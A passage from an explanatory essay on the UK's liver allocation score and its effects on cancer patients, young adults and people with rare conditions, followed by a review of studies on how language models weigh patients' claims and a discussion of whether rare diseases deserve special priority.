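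The cancer models were also based on only 660 registrations, compared with 3,859 for chronic liver disease. By 2020, the number of usable cancer registrations had risen to 1,234, according to NHS Blood and Transplant (2020). New estimates took effect on 4 October 2022.

Patients with cancer still got transplants while the fault lasted. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, between 77% and 85% of those who joined the list in the scheme's first year had a transplant within a year, depending on the quarter, compared with 71% to 79% of patients with chronic liver disease. Doctors probably gave cancer patients the livers that centres allocate themselves. If so, people corrected much of the algorithm's error, though they had to use livers that fail more often.

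The effect of the 2022 update is harder to judge. The share of cancer patients who had a transplant within a year fell to between 46% and 65% for those who joined the waiting list in 2020/21, then recovered to between 63% and 71% for those who joined in 2023/24. The pandemic could account for much of both changes. In April 2025 patient groups were still asking NHS Blood and Transplant whether the update had worked as intended.

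The score's defenders replied to Attia and colleagues in the *Lancet*, and a reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of the letters. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to the fall in deaths on the waiting list. Qu and Schmelzle observed that MELD, the severity score that the critics preferred, also has problems with cancer patients.

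Raj's argument could justify giving many cancer patients low priority, but not predicting that a patient will live longer untreated because they have a tumour. Designers can avoid that prediction and still rank patients by benefit, for instance by using a single model for patients with and without cancer, as *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes for the United States. There, unlike in the UK, the imbalance favours patients with cancer, who wait less and die less often on the list than other patients.

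### How a five-year limit affects young adults

The designers stopped counting after five years because they had follow-up data for that long and not for longer. Consider two invented patients, Dina, who is 30, and Frank, who is 62:

| | Dina | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, without a transplant | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Years lived in the next five, with one | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| **Gain within five years** | **1.0** | **2.8** |
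| Years lived in total, without a transplant | 6 | 2 |
| Years lived in total, with one | 35 | 12.5 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **29** | **10.5** |

Frank gets the liver because the score counts only the first five years, when his gain is nearly three times Dina's. Over their lifetimes, she would gain nearly three times as much as he would, but the score does not count 28 of her 29 extra years or about eight of his.

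Dina and Frank can expect almost the same number of years with the transplant, because the score counts no more than five years and most people survive that long. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most real patients are similar, with a predicted survival of about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. Utility therefore barely affects the ranking. Although the designers chose this scheme over ranking by need, it ranks patients mostly by need, meaning how soon each would die without a liver. Dina would overtake Frank only if she became so ill that she could expect less than 1.7 years without a transplant.

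Attia's group measured the effect on real patients in a second study, published in 2024. It used representative synthetic data and the records of people the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. The two groups were equally ill by the UK's older severity score, UKELD, with a median of 56 in each.

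| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant, in days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, in days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score highly enough to expect an offer while their UKELD was still below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger ones needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the team used for comparison, did not give priority by age. (Eurotransplant allocates organs for a group of European countries.)

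Nearly all of the difference in score comes from predicted survival without a transplant, and Attia's group warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make that prediction inaccurate. One problem is that very ill patients tend to get transplants, which removes them from the data on untreated patients. If the score overestimates how long young patients can survive without a transplant, part of their disadvantage comes from error. If the prediction is right, ranking purely by risk of death would also favour older patients.

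The 2024 study offers some support for the score. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients and the death rate evened out across ages. But equalising deaths on the waiting list can still sacrifice many life-years, because a death at 30 means more lost years than a death at 62. NHS Blood and Transplant's stated aims include life-years gained, with no mention of a limit. Judged by that aim, the score's limit is a mistake in the target variable.

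In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group had warned the designers that a five-year limit would underestimate what young adults gain. It also warned that young adults would have to compete directly with all other adults, whereas children had some priority of their own. Narayanan and colleagues note that even a 2024 paper on the score discusses the limit without mentioning its effect on young patients.

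The problem became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that people under 40 could get a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received transplants after ranking first in the country, and another 285 had received livers by other routes.

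Those figures disprove the claim that young adults have no chance. The score directs roughly 330 transplants a year, so the 133 that went to young adults over three years are about 13% of the total. About a quarter of the adults who join the elective list are 46 or younger, and the share under 40 must be smaller, so their 13% may not be far below their share of the list. But a count of transplants doesn't show how ill people had to become to get one, which is the complaint that the Edinburgh study supports. Also, more than two-thirds of the young adults in these figures got their livers by a route that did not use the score.

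### A separate list for unusual conditions

Some people need a new liver for reasons that the score does not capture. NHS Blood and Transplant calls their conditions "variant syndromes". Examples include polycystic liver disease, which can look mild on blood tests, and the relentless itching that some liver diseases cause. These patients may have a very poor quality of life without being close to death, so a score based on predicted survival would rank most of them near the bottom.

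The scheme therefore ranks patients with variant syndromes on a separate list. When a liver reaches the stage for ordinary adult patients, the computer randomly picks a list, with a 90% chance of the main list and a 10% chance of the variant list. If it picks the variant list, the first offer goes to the person who has waited longest, regardless of predicted survival, among those with a suitable blood group who weigh within 10 kg of the donor. The 10% is meant to match the share of new adult patients who have a variant syndrome, and NHS Blood and Transplant reviews it regularly.

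This simple constraint guarantees that livers will go to the variant list even if every patient on the main list would gain more years. It also means that nobody has to estimate how long a person with a very rare disease will survive. One drawback is that the main models include no information about variant patients, because the statisticians who re-estimated the score in 2020 left these patients out of their data.

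The 90-month review reports the results of the lottery. Its figures on liver offers exclude two short periods, in 2019 and 2020, when the scheme was not running normally.

| | Main list | Variant list |
|---|---|---|
| Livers assigned by the lottery | 4,419 | 491 |
| Accepted for a named patient and transplanted | 2,389 | 209 |
| Share of assigned livers used this way | 54% | 43% |
| Share of all 2,598 such transplants | 92% | 8% |
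| Share of adults joining the elective list | 91% | 7% |

The lottery assigned 491 of 4,910 livers to the variant list, exactly the 10% its designers intended. Variant patients made up 7.4% of new adult patients and received 8% of the transplants that followed. By this measure they got about their proportionate share, probably much more than a ranking by predicted survival would have given them.

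Patients on the variant list received 8% instead of 10% because fewer of the livers assigned to them led to a transplant. The list is short, and the narrower weight range further reduces the number of possible recipients for each liver. Surgeons may also be choosier for a patient who can wait. Ten of the 69 patients who received 11 or more offers were on the variant list, about twice the list's share of registrations. In a queue ordered by waiting time, a patient whose team declines a liver stays at the top and gets the next offer.

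The allowance could also become too small. Variant patients fell to 5% of adult registrations in 2020/21 but rose to 10% in 2024/25. If they wait longer than other patients, their share of registrations will understate their share of the people waiting.

These figures also do not show whether people with any particular rare condition do well. The variant list combines many diseases, and NHS Blood and Transplant warns that its quarterly outcomes for the group are often based on fewer than five patients. People with one of the rarest diseases on the list could do badly for years without visibly changing the totals. The figures exclude livers that centres allocate themselves and do not measure how much patients suffered while waiting.

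PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, describes some of that suffering. One patient went on the variant list because of an itch that made sleep almost impossible and ended their working life. They received a liver at 46, exactly two years after their assessment. They had known the variant list would probably mean a longer wait, and their less common blood group made it longer still.

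### A rare disease on the main list

A rare disease does not automatically qualify a patient for the variant list. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) scars and narrows the bile ducts and can eventually destroy the liver. PSC is rare, but it is one of the leading reasons for a liver transplant in the UK, so the score ranks people with PSC alongside everyone else who has chronic liver disease.

PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), reports in *NLOS* that these patients commonly wait longer than others. It says this is because the score favours older patients, while many people develop PSC in their twenties or thirties and so are young when they need a liver. The score also doesn't count the repeated infections, exhaustion and itching that the disease can cause. Doctors have made up for some of this by giving PSC patients the livers that centres allocate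 themselves, which the charity calls a lifeline.

The size of the disadvantage is uncertain, because the charity represents people with the disease and NHS Blood and Transplant's 90-month figures do not separate PSC from other chronic liver diseases. But the mechanism is plausible, given what the Edinburgh study found about age. The case also shows a weakness of reserving livers for a category, because the reserve does not protect people whose disease is rare overall but common enough among transplant patients to count as ordinary, however poorly the score describes their condition.

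PSC patients are not necessarily worse off on the main list. If they become critically ill, they can rise to the top within days, while patients on the variant list have to wait for those ahead of them. Moving all PSC patients to the variant list would also lengthen the wait there, unless NHS Blood and Transplant raised the 10% share to match.

### What the 2025 review proposed

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme, and in March 2025 patients could take part through a survey that the British Liver Trust publicised in *Your voice matters* (2025). In April, the seven patient groups asked for the algorithm to be independently checked, the weight it gives to age to be reconsidered, and patients' quality of life to be taken into account. They accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but objected that the score measures only survival and that some people wait for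 years in a condition they described as existing rather than living.

A draft of the review's recommendations was ready by September 2025. According to PSC Support, which responded to it point by point, the draft proposed these changes:

- A score based on need would replace the present one. It would add quality of life and other clinical factors to UKELD, the measure of severity that the UK used before 2018.
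- Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients with cancer and variant syndromes would join a single system with everyone else. People with certain diagnoses would get standard exception points, which are extra priority for patients whose score understates their claim.
- Patients would be able to appeal against their priority. The existing National Appeals Panel deals with whether someone can join the list, which is a separate matter.
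- Patients and doctors would have a tool for calculating scores themselves.

Giving up benefit as the goal may change less in practice than the apparent reversal of the 2014 decision suggests, because the present score already depends mostly on need. Changing how the score uses age could matter more. The younger and older patients in the Edinburgh study had the same median UKELD, so a score based on UKELD without age would have ranked the two groups about equally on average.

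The single list is the biggest change for people with rare conditions. Today the lottery assigns them a tenth of the livers regardless of their scores. On a single list, their share would depend on their exception points, and so on who set those points and on what evidence. A committee could give more points to someone with unbearable symptoms than to someone with mild ones, which isn't possible in the present queue. It could also set the points too low for a disease that none of its members had treated. PSC Support backs the single list but regards appeals, or some freedom for centres to choose recipients, as critical. It also wants centres to keep control of the livers they now allocate themselves until the new system has proved fair.

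Measuring quality of life will be difficult. The draft acknowledged that validated tools are lacking in this setting, and PSC Support agrees. Any measure would have to compare, for example, constant itching with repeated infections, and patients would know that reporting a worse quality of life could get them a liver sooner.

The charity was also worried about delay. It cited the draft as showing that changes to the scheme were still not in place more than five years after advisers had agreed them, and called for the redesigned scheme to have enough resources, including suitable IT systems, to make agreed changes quickly. In November 2025 statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The next month Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the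 review was complete and that implementation would follow, but gave no starting date. He named two people to lead it: Lisa Mumford, who heads the organisation's transplant statistics, and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 paper that exposed the cancer fault.

*Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a July 2026 paper, describes the TBS as the current method, which suggests that the old score was still in use well after that announcement. Papers take months to publish, so this is weak evidence about the exact date. At the end of March 2025, during the review, 584 adults were on the active waiting list, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026).

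## How do language models choose between patients?

The UK's liver score has a formula, so researchers could find its fault by adding a tumour to a simulated patient and recalculating the score. A language model has no formula for ranking patients. Its developers train it on text and then on ratings of its answers, and they don't specify how it should weigh patients' competing claims. Some publish general principles. Anthropic, for example, tells its models to weigh autonomy, protection from harm, wellbeing and equal treatment (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 2026), but that leaves open which value takes priority when two conflict.

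Learning a model's priorities requires giving it choices and recording what it picks. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation has announced work on using language models in organ allocation, so how these models choose is a practical question.

### Dilemmas about rare diseases

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, ran the experiment most relevant to rare conditions. They started with 2,263 diseases from two catalogues, Orphanet and OMIM. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote short cases about patients with these diseases, each ending in a choice between two actions that a doctor could defend. Language models playing a clinician and a bioethicist criticised the drafts, and six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds reviewed those that remained, which left 208 dilemmas.

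Each action stood for one of four values in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (improving the patient's health), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (sharing scarce resources fairly). In one case, a 35-year-old woman with an inherited disease that stiffens her legs asks for an experimental gene therapy. Some patients have improved on it, but nearly as many have suffered irreversible harm. Giving her the therapy favours autonomy, and advising against it favours non-maleficence. The models received the case without these labels and had to answer with only A or B.

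Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers. For each of four values, they calculated a win rate, which is how often a model chose that value when it was an option. A model that answered at random would score about 50% on each. Justice had the highest win rate in every model, from 57% for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Win rates for the other values varied more between models. For example, Qwen3-14B chose non-maleficence in 31% of the dilemmas where it was an option, while DeepSeek-V3 chose it in 58%.

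People disagree about what a just allocation is, so the researchers divided justice into four kinds:

| Kind of justice | What it takes into account |
|---|---|
| Need | Sicker patients may require the same resource |
| Equity | Barriers such as language or location keep other people with rare diseases from getting the same care |
| Equality | A very costly therapy (say, $2 million a year) may use up a disproportionate share of the budget |
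| Overall benefit | The choice affects other people with rare diseases, for instance when a patient who is unlikely to finish a trial takes a place in it |

In the justice choices, the models picked equality more often than need or equity. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models favour equal distribution over medical need and may give too little weight to how ill a patient is.

The definition of equality makes this conclusion doubtful. Equality usually means giving everyone the same share or chance, but here it means doubting whether one patient's therapy is worth its cost. That is close to ranking patients by health gained per dollar. A model that chose "equality" may simply have turned down an expensive drug. The size of the equality component also depends on how many of the dilemmas offered equality as an option.

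All four kinds of justice are about people other than the patient in the case, so it is safer to conclude only that the models usually favoured other people over a patient with a rare disease when both had claims on the same resources. The preference was moderate, since even the models that most often chose justice decided against it in three out of ten dilemmas.

### Does it matter who is deciding?

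Most of the cases said who had to make the decision: a committee, a medical team or an individual. To measure how closely this went with the value chosen, Zhao and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one):

*V* = √(χ² / (*n* × *m*))

Here *n* is the number of answers, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the counts are from those expected if the two variables were unrelated. *m* is one less than the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer. Suppose a model answers 100 committee cases and 100 individual cases, and chooses justice in 75 of the first and 25 of the second. If the decision-maker made no difference, we would expect the model to choose justice in 50 of each. Then χ² is 50, *n* is 200 and *m* is 1, so *V* is 0.5.

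The researchers found a *V* of 0.504 for the decision-maker, conventionally a large association. *V* was 0.206 for the type of patient (such as a pregnant woman, or a child whose parents decide), 0.181 for the patient's age and 0.067 for the model that gave the answer.

They then calculated odds ratios for three GPT models, using only the dilemmas that offered the value in question. The odds of a choice are the chance that a model makes it divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of choosing autonomy were 5.71 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was (95% confidence interval 3.41 to 9.56), and 3.72 times as high when a medical team was deciding. If a model chose autonomy in 30% of committee cases, a ratio of 5.71 would mean it did so in 71% of individual cases. For beneficence, the ratios were 4.23 for individuals and 3.46 for medical teams, with wide margins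 of error. The odds of choosing non-maleficence did not clearly differ.

Zhao and colleagues call this pattern an authority bias, but the choice of cases could have produced much of it. The three GPT models gave 324 answers to justice dilemmas set in committees, 27 to those set in medical teams and six to those set with individuals. That is 108, nine and two dilemmas per model. A model could rarely choose justice for an individual, because almost no individual case offered it. With cases distributed like this, even a model that chose at random would produce a *V* of roughly 0.3 or more.

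The odds ratios have a similar problem. In committee cases, autonomy usually competed with justice, the value the models chose most often, while in individual cases it nearly always competed with a different value. A better test would present the same dilemma three times, changing only the decision-maker.

The study has other weaknesses. GPT-4.1 both wrote the cases and was one of the models tested. No doctors or patients answered the dilemmas, so we don't know whether they would have chosen differently. The models were also older than those in use in late 2026.

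Chandak and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the rare-disease study, did compare models with doctors. They gave 50 dilemmas from across medicine to 12 leading models and 25 American physicians, then estimated the weight each gave to the same four values. They found no sign of a priority common to all the models, and the models' weights varied about as much as the physicians' did. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight, while four models, including GPT-5.2, gave it between 6% and 13%.

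The models in the rare-disease study may therefore favour justice partly because many of its cases are about committees and costly treatments. But the estimates by Chandak and colleagues are imprecise too. When eight physicians relabelled the 50 cases, each pair agreed on only 59% of the labels on average, and the new labels changed the top-ranked value for half of the models. Zhao and colleagues labelled their cases with a version of the same method.

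### Who gets the kidney?

A simpler experiment avoids labels by describing two patients and one organ. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models kidney dilemmas that members of the public had answered in earlier studies. The results therefore don't show that models disagree with transplant specialists. Euronews wrongly described the human comparison group as doctors.

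In the first experiment, the patients could differ in age, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis and number of dependants. When only age or only drinking differed, the models generally agreed with most people, who favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The models were less predictable about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer.

A second experiment tested what happened when these preferences conflicted. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. This gave eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The 289 people in the original study generally put age first, choosing a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker in the same health. Many of the models put drinking first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients'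 age or health, while two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

Mathematicians call such a rule lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A patient who loses on the first factor can't make up for it on another, however much they would gain from the organ. The American lung score, by contrast, lets a patient who has few points for one factor make them up on another.

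These priorities were not stable. The models normally saw their earlier answers while working through the pairs. Without that history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put age first instead of drinking. A hospital that tested a model in one long conversation could therefore get a different ranking than if it started a new conversation for each pair.

In a third set of cases, on which people had disagreed in an earlier study, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and less to the time spent waiting. Favouring years gained could disadvantage patients whose rare disease limits how long they would live after a transplant, much as an explicit objective of maximising life-years does.

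Each model's answers also varied much less than answers varied from person to person. In the first experiment, 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the eight models with reported figures. The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most kinds of case, but the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

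Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models, which means they trained them further on a small set of examples, to make their choices more like people's. They used 30 decisions from each of 132 people for training and another ten from each for testing. The best model, Qwen3-14B, predicted 58% of the test decisions before fine-tuning and 77% after. With the coin as a third option, it predicted 45% before and 66% after.

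That is a large improvement, but a decision tree trained on the same data did about as well, at 78% and 64%. A decision tree is a chart of simple questions that anyone can inspect, so the language model added complexity without a clear gain in accuracy. The fine-tuned models also flipped the coin in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models chose a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

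### When the patients are medically equal

Three of the same researchers later found, in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, that newer models mostly chose to decide at random which of two patients should get a kidney (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The patients were alike except that one had damaged their own health, for example by heavy drinking. In an earlier study, 68% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. The models did so in 25% of answers without extended reasoning and 9% with it.

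On average, the models and people rated the patient almost equally responsible for the behaviour, at 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But the models rated it more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people.

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether wording explained why their results differed from the earlier study's, but the models still randomised when the option was to "flip a coin". They attribute the difference to their scenario, in which the patients were medically equal and differed only in past behaviour. The newer models may also partly explain it. But a model that randomises between equal patients may not do so when a patient with a rare disease would benefit slightly less than the other.

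When a model has no option to choose at random between equally matched patients, irrelevant details can decide which one it picks. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) made a GPT-5 model choose 30,618 times which of two patients should get a resource, such as an earlier specialist appointment or a place with a complex-care team. They told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, but varied the descriptions in eight ways, such as race, job and whether the patient had donated to the hospital.

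The model chose the first patient listed 77% of the time. After allowing for that, the researchers estimated how often it would choose a patient over someone who differed in only one respect:

| Patient | Compared with | Estimated chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 81% |
| Black | White | 66% |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 41% |
| Major donor to the hospital | Not a donor | 32% |
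| High-status job | Hourly or service job | 31% |

The model favoured Black patients, whereas the American care-management algorithm was biased against them. Nobody had told the model to give priority to disadvantaged groups, though some people would defend doing so. Gandhi and Balas warn that their design probably exaggerates the effects, because the model could not randomise, express uncertainty or refer the case to a person. They also tested only one model, on one day in October 2025.

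### From the test to the hospital

Forced-choice tests can show which considerations sway a model, but the size of the effect depends on how the tester asks. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, described two patients who would each gain about 20 QALYs if treatment worked. Patient A had an 85% chance of success, for an expected gain of 17 QALYs, and patient B's chance was slightly lower. The models first divided a probability between the two patients. They then answered again after the researchers added one sentence, such as that B came from a lower-income background and A did not.

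In half of the 32 comparisons, the sentence had a measurably different effect depending on whether the model could see its first answer. Where the difference was clear, GPT-5-mini always shifted further towards patient B when it could see that answer, while DeepSeek V4 Flash usually shifted less. A hospital's software might show a model its previous recommendations or hide them, and few doctors would know which it does.

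A model's choices can also depend on whether it is asked to pick one patient or rank them all. Murray and colleagues used real records from the American kidney waiting list, with 20 kidneys and 15 compatible candidates for each. They asked three models either to pick one candidate or to rank all 15. When they removed the medical details, Gemini 2.0 Pro picked fewer Black candidates when choosing one but placed more of them high in its full rankings. An auditor who tested only one of these tasks could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

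Murray and colleagues also asked the models whether a kidney and a patient were compatible in blood type, height and weight. Given the exact criteria, the models were right 80% to 88% of the time. A few lines of code would get every case right, which is a good reason to use code for these checks. The models tested are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Adding ethical principles to a model's instructions may not help. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025), in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, tested six models on mass-casualty cases written by healthcare professionals, and the models did worse when the instructions included guiding principles. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared ten models on emergency triage for children and found that larger or medically trained models were not reliably less biased.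 A small model the researchers had fine-tuned was the least affected by irrelevant details in most analyses.

When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose from their dilemmas, the models still recommended one of the two options about 99% of the time. Most models also gave the same answer in at least nine of ten attempts on most cases, although the physicians were often split. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got support from more than 70% of the physicians.

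Such consistency could harm a patient with an unusual disease. Suppose 40% of doctors would give that patient a scarce treatment. The patient might see one of those doctors, or find one through a second opinion. But if every hospital used the same model, and it made the same choice as the other 60%, the patient couldn't get the treatment at any hospital.

Many of these tests are also easier than the real task in a hospital, because they state each patient's prognosis or say that the patients are medically equal. This isolates how a model weighs patients' claims, but a model in use would often have to estimate the prognosis itself, which is harder for rare diseases.

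None of these experiments set out to compare a patient who has a rare disease with one who has a common disease and would benefit equally. All 208 dilemmas written for Zhao and colleagues involve rare diseases, so they can't show whether the models would treat a common disease differently. Gandhi and Balas's method could answer that question. A tester would describe two patients with the same need and expected benefit who differ only in diagnosis, swap the order in which they appear, and let the model choose at random. The test would have to use the hospital's own model and instructions, and the hospital would have to repeat it whenever either changed.

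## Is it fair to accept the result when people with rare conditions get less?

Few people would defend a ranking that underestimates how much patients with a rare condition would gain, because correcting it gives those patients more treatment and also raises total health. It is harder to decide whether to accept a ranking whose estimates are accurate. In the example with 100 treatment slots, patients with the rare disease would gain 4 life-years each and patients with the common disease would gain 5, so a hospital that maximises life-years treats nobody with the rare disease.

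### The case for accepting

Every slot that the hospital gives to a patient with the rare disease is taken from someone who would have gained a year more. That person's loss is just as real, but it can be much harder to see, especially when the scarce resource is money. When a patient is refused a drug, we know who they are, and a charity or newspaper may take up their case. If the health service pays for the drug, other patients may wait months longer for operations or have one nurse fewer on their ward, and nobody will ever trace their loss to the drug. *NICE's new methods* explains that many people think judging treatments by health gained per pound is sound because it gives due weight to the patients who lose when money is moved, as well as to those who gain.

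Other patients can lose a lot when a health service pays for an expensive drug for a rare condition. In 2016 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the NHS in England should pay for new treatments, rejected Orkambi, a drug for cystic fibrosis. The drug cost £200,000 to £350,000 per QALY, while NICE's usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000. If the NHS could have produced a QALY elsewhere for £30,000, other patients would have lost 7 to 12 QALYs for each one gained by people with cystic fibrosis.

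Some philosophers object to adding up gains across different people. *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) describes Gabriele Badano's version of the objection, which is that justice concerns the interests of separate persons, while cost-effectiveness analysis measures the benefit produced. This objection has little force in the 100-slot example because one patient loses a slot for each patient who gains one. We can compare those two patients without adding anything up, and the one with the common disease has more to lose.

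The objection is stronger for expensive drugs, because decisions about drug budgets depend much more on whether it is right to add up small losses. In the earlier example of the $300,000 drug, the patient who would gain 10 years has more at stake than any one of the six people turned away to pay for it, and only their combined loss counts against treating her. Organs are usually like the slots, because a transplant uses one organ whoever receives it.

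Another argument is based on what people would choose in advance. If the 200 patients in the example could pick a rule before any of them knew which disease they would have, they would all have a reason to prefer maximising life-years, because it would give them an average of 2.5 years each, compared with 2.45 if 100 names were drawn at random. But a cautious person might give up a small part of the average to avoid a 10% risk of having no chance of treatment. The argument is also less convincing for inherited diseases, since a child born with one never had a chance of benefiting from the rule.

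### Should rarity itself count?

In *Orphan drugs and the NHS* (2005), the health economists McCabe, Claxton and Tsuchiya made the best-known case against paying more for a treatment because few people need it. (An orphan drug is a drug for a rare disease.) They imagined two diseases that are equally severe and respond equally well to treatment. Disease J affects one person in 10,000 and disease K one in 1,000. Suppose it costs £1,000 to treat a patient with J and £100 to treat one with K, so a budget of £1,000 can treat one person with J or ten with K. Choosing the person with J means valuing that person's health ten times as highly as the health of someone with K. The economists thought rarity alone could not justify this, though they wrote that most people would think it unacceptable to deny treatment to patients with J simply because their disease is rare.

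McCabe and colleagues also rejected two arguments about drug development. The first is that a drug for a small market costs a lot per patient to develop. That may explain the price, but the health service still has to decide whether the health gained is worth paying for. The second is that high prices encourage research with benefits that companies would otherwise ignore. The researchers accepted that companies may invest too little for this reason, but the same is true of research on common diseases, and governments can support research through grants, tax relief and patents.

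They are more favourable to rare diseases when it comes to evidence. Trials with few patients leave doubt about how well a drug works, but a wrong decision about 50 patients does much less damage than one about 50,000. A health service can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for a rare disease without making a special exception.

McCabe and colleagues also worried that an exception for rare diseases would keep expanding. There were already more than 6,000 rare diseases, and the researchers expected genetics to split common diseases into many rare ones. Companies would then have a reason to seek special status for each.

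Sheehan (2005), in a letter also headed *Orphan drugs and the NHS*, agreed that rarity has no value in itself, but replied that fairness involves more than cost-effectiveness. In his view, the main issue is the cost of the treatments and how much weight to give it. His objection is fair, because McCabe and colleagues show that a system whose objective is total health has no reason to make an exception for rare diseases, but don't prove that total health is the right objective. They acknowledge that a health service could instead aim for equal health or give priority to severe illness, but argue that it would have to apply the new aim to everyone, including people with common diseases.

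Magalhaes (2021) argues that leaving rare diseases untreated seems wrong because of their severity, not their rarity. If two diseases each had ten patients and no treatment, but one caused a mild rash and the other killed in childhood, few people would want to pay extra to treat the rash. A common disease that killed children and had no treatment would seem just as urgent as the rare fatal one. The philosopher Niklas Juth reached a similar conclusion in *For the Sake of Justice* (2017), where he rejected several arguments from justice for paying more for orphan drugs.

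Magalhaes concludes that policy should make a disease's prevalence irrelevant to funding. This could require more than leaving prevalence out of the formula, because a disease's rarity raises the price of drugs for it and reduces the evidence for them. The price problem doesn't arise with organs, since a donated liver is equally scarce whoever receives it.

### Which principles compete with total health?

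The standard list of allocation principles comes from Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel's *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009). They sort the principles into four families. Segal's *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* uses these families as examples of rationing strategies. The last column shows how each family would allocate the 100 slots.

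| Aim | Possible rules | Patients with the rare disease who get a slot |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery; first come, first served | About 10 of 20 in a lottery |
| Favour the worst off | Sickest first; youngest first | Depends on how ill or young they are |
| Maximise total benefit | Save the most lives; save the most life-years | None, if the aim is life-years |
| Promote or reward social usefulness | Priority for essential workers or past donors | Depends on what they do, or have done |

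Persad and his colleagues argued that a fair system has to combine several principles. Anyone using an algorithm that only maximises life-years therefore has to justify leaving out the others.

**Priority to the worse off.** Many people think that someone who will die within a year without treatment has a stronger claim to it than someone with ten years left, even if it would add slightly less time to the first person's life. A simple way to quantify this is to value a life by the square root of its remaining years, so each extra year counts for less than the one before.

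| Patient | Years without treatment | Years with treatment | Years gained | Gain in square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease, close to death | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Common disease, less ill | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Common disease, close to death | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1.45 |

The patient with the rare disease now ranks above the less ill patient with the common one, despite gaining a year less. But she still ranks below the third patient, who is as ill as she is and would gain more. Giving priority to the worse off helps people with rare diseases when their diseases are more severe, which they often are, but it helps people with severe common diseases just as much. It is a good reason to add severity to an objective that ignores it, but it gives no reason to favour the rare disease further once severity is included.

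**Equal chances.** In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek considered a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He said he would toss a coin, because each of the six has a life to lose and no one suffers the loss of five lives. Tossing a coin between diseases J and K would treat 5.5 people on average instead of ten. Most philosophers find this hard to accept, especially when the numbers are larger, such as one person against a million.

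In 1990, John Broome proposed the more moderate view that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. If we can't divide what they need, a lottery at least gives each of them a chance, and we can give people with stronger claims a better one. If the hospital with 100 slots made each patient's chance proportional to their gain from treatment, each patient with the rare disease would have a 41% chance and each patient with the common one a 51% chance. The expected total would be 492 life-years instead of 500. If patients with the rare disease would gain only half a year each, their chance would fall to about 5%.

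Broome also thought that a large enough loss of benefit could outweigh fairness. The objection to any lottery is that some patients will lose treatment by chance to people who would gain less from it. This objection is strong when the difference in benefit is large. It is fairly weak when one patient would gain 4 years and another would gain 5, because the first patient has nearly as good a claim.

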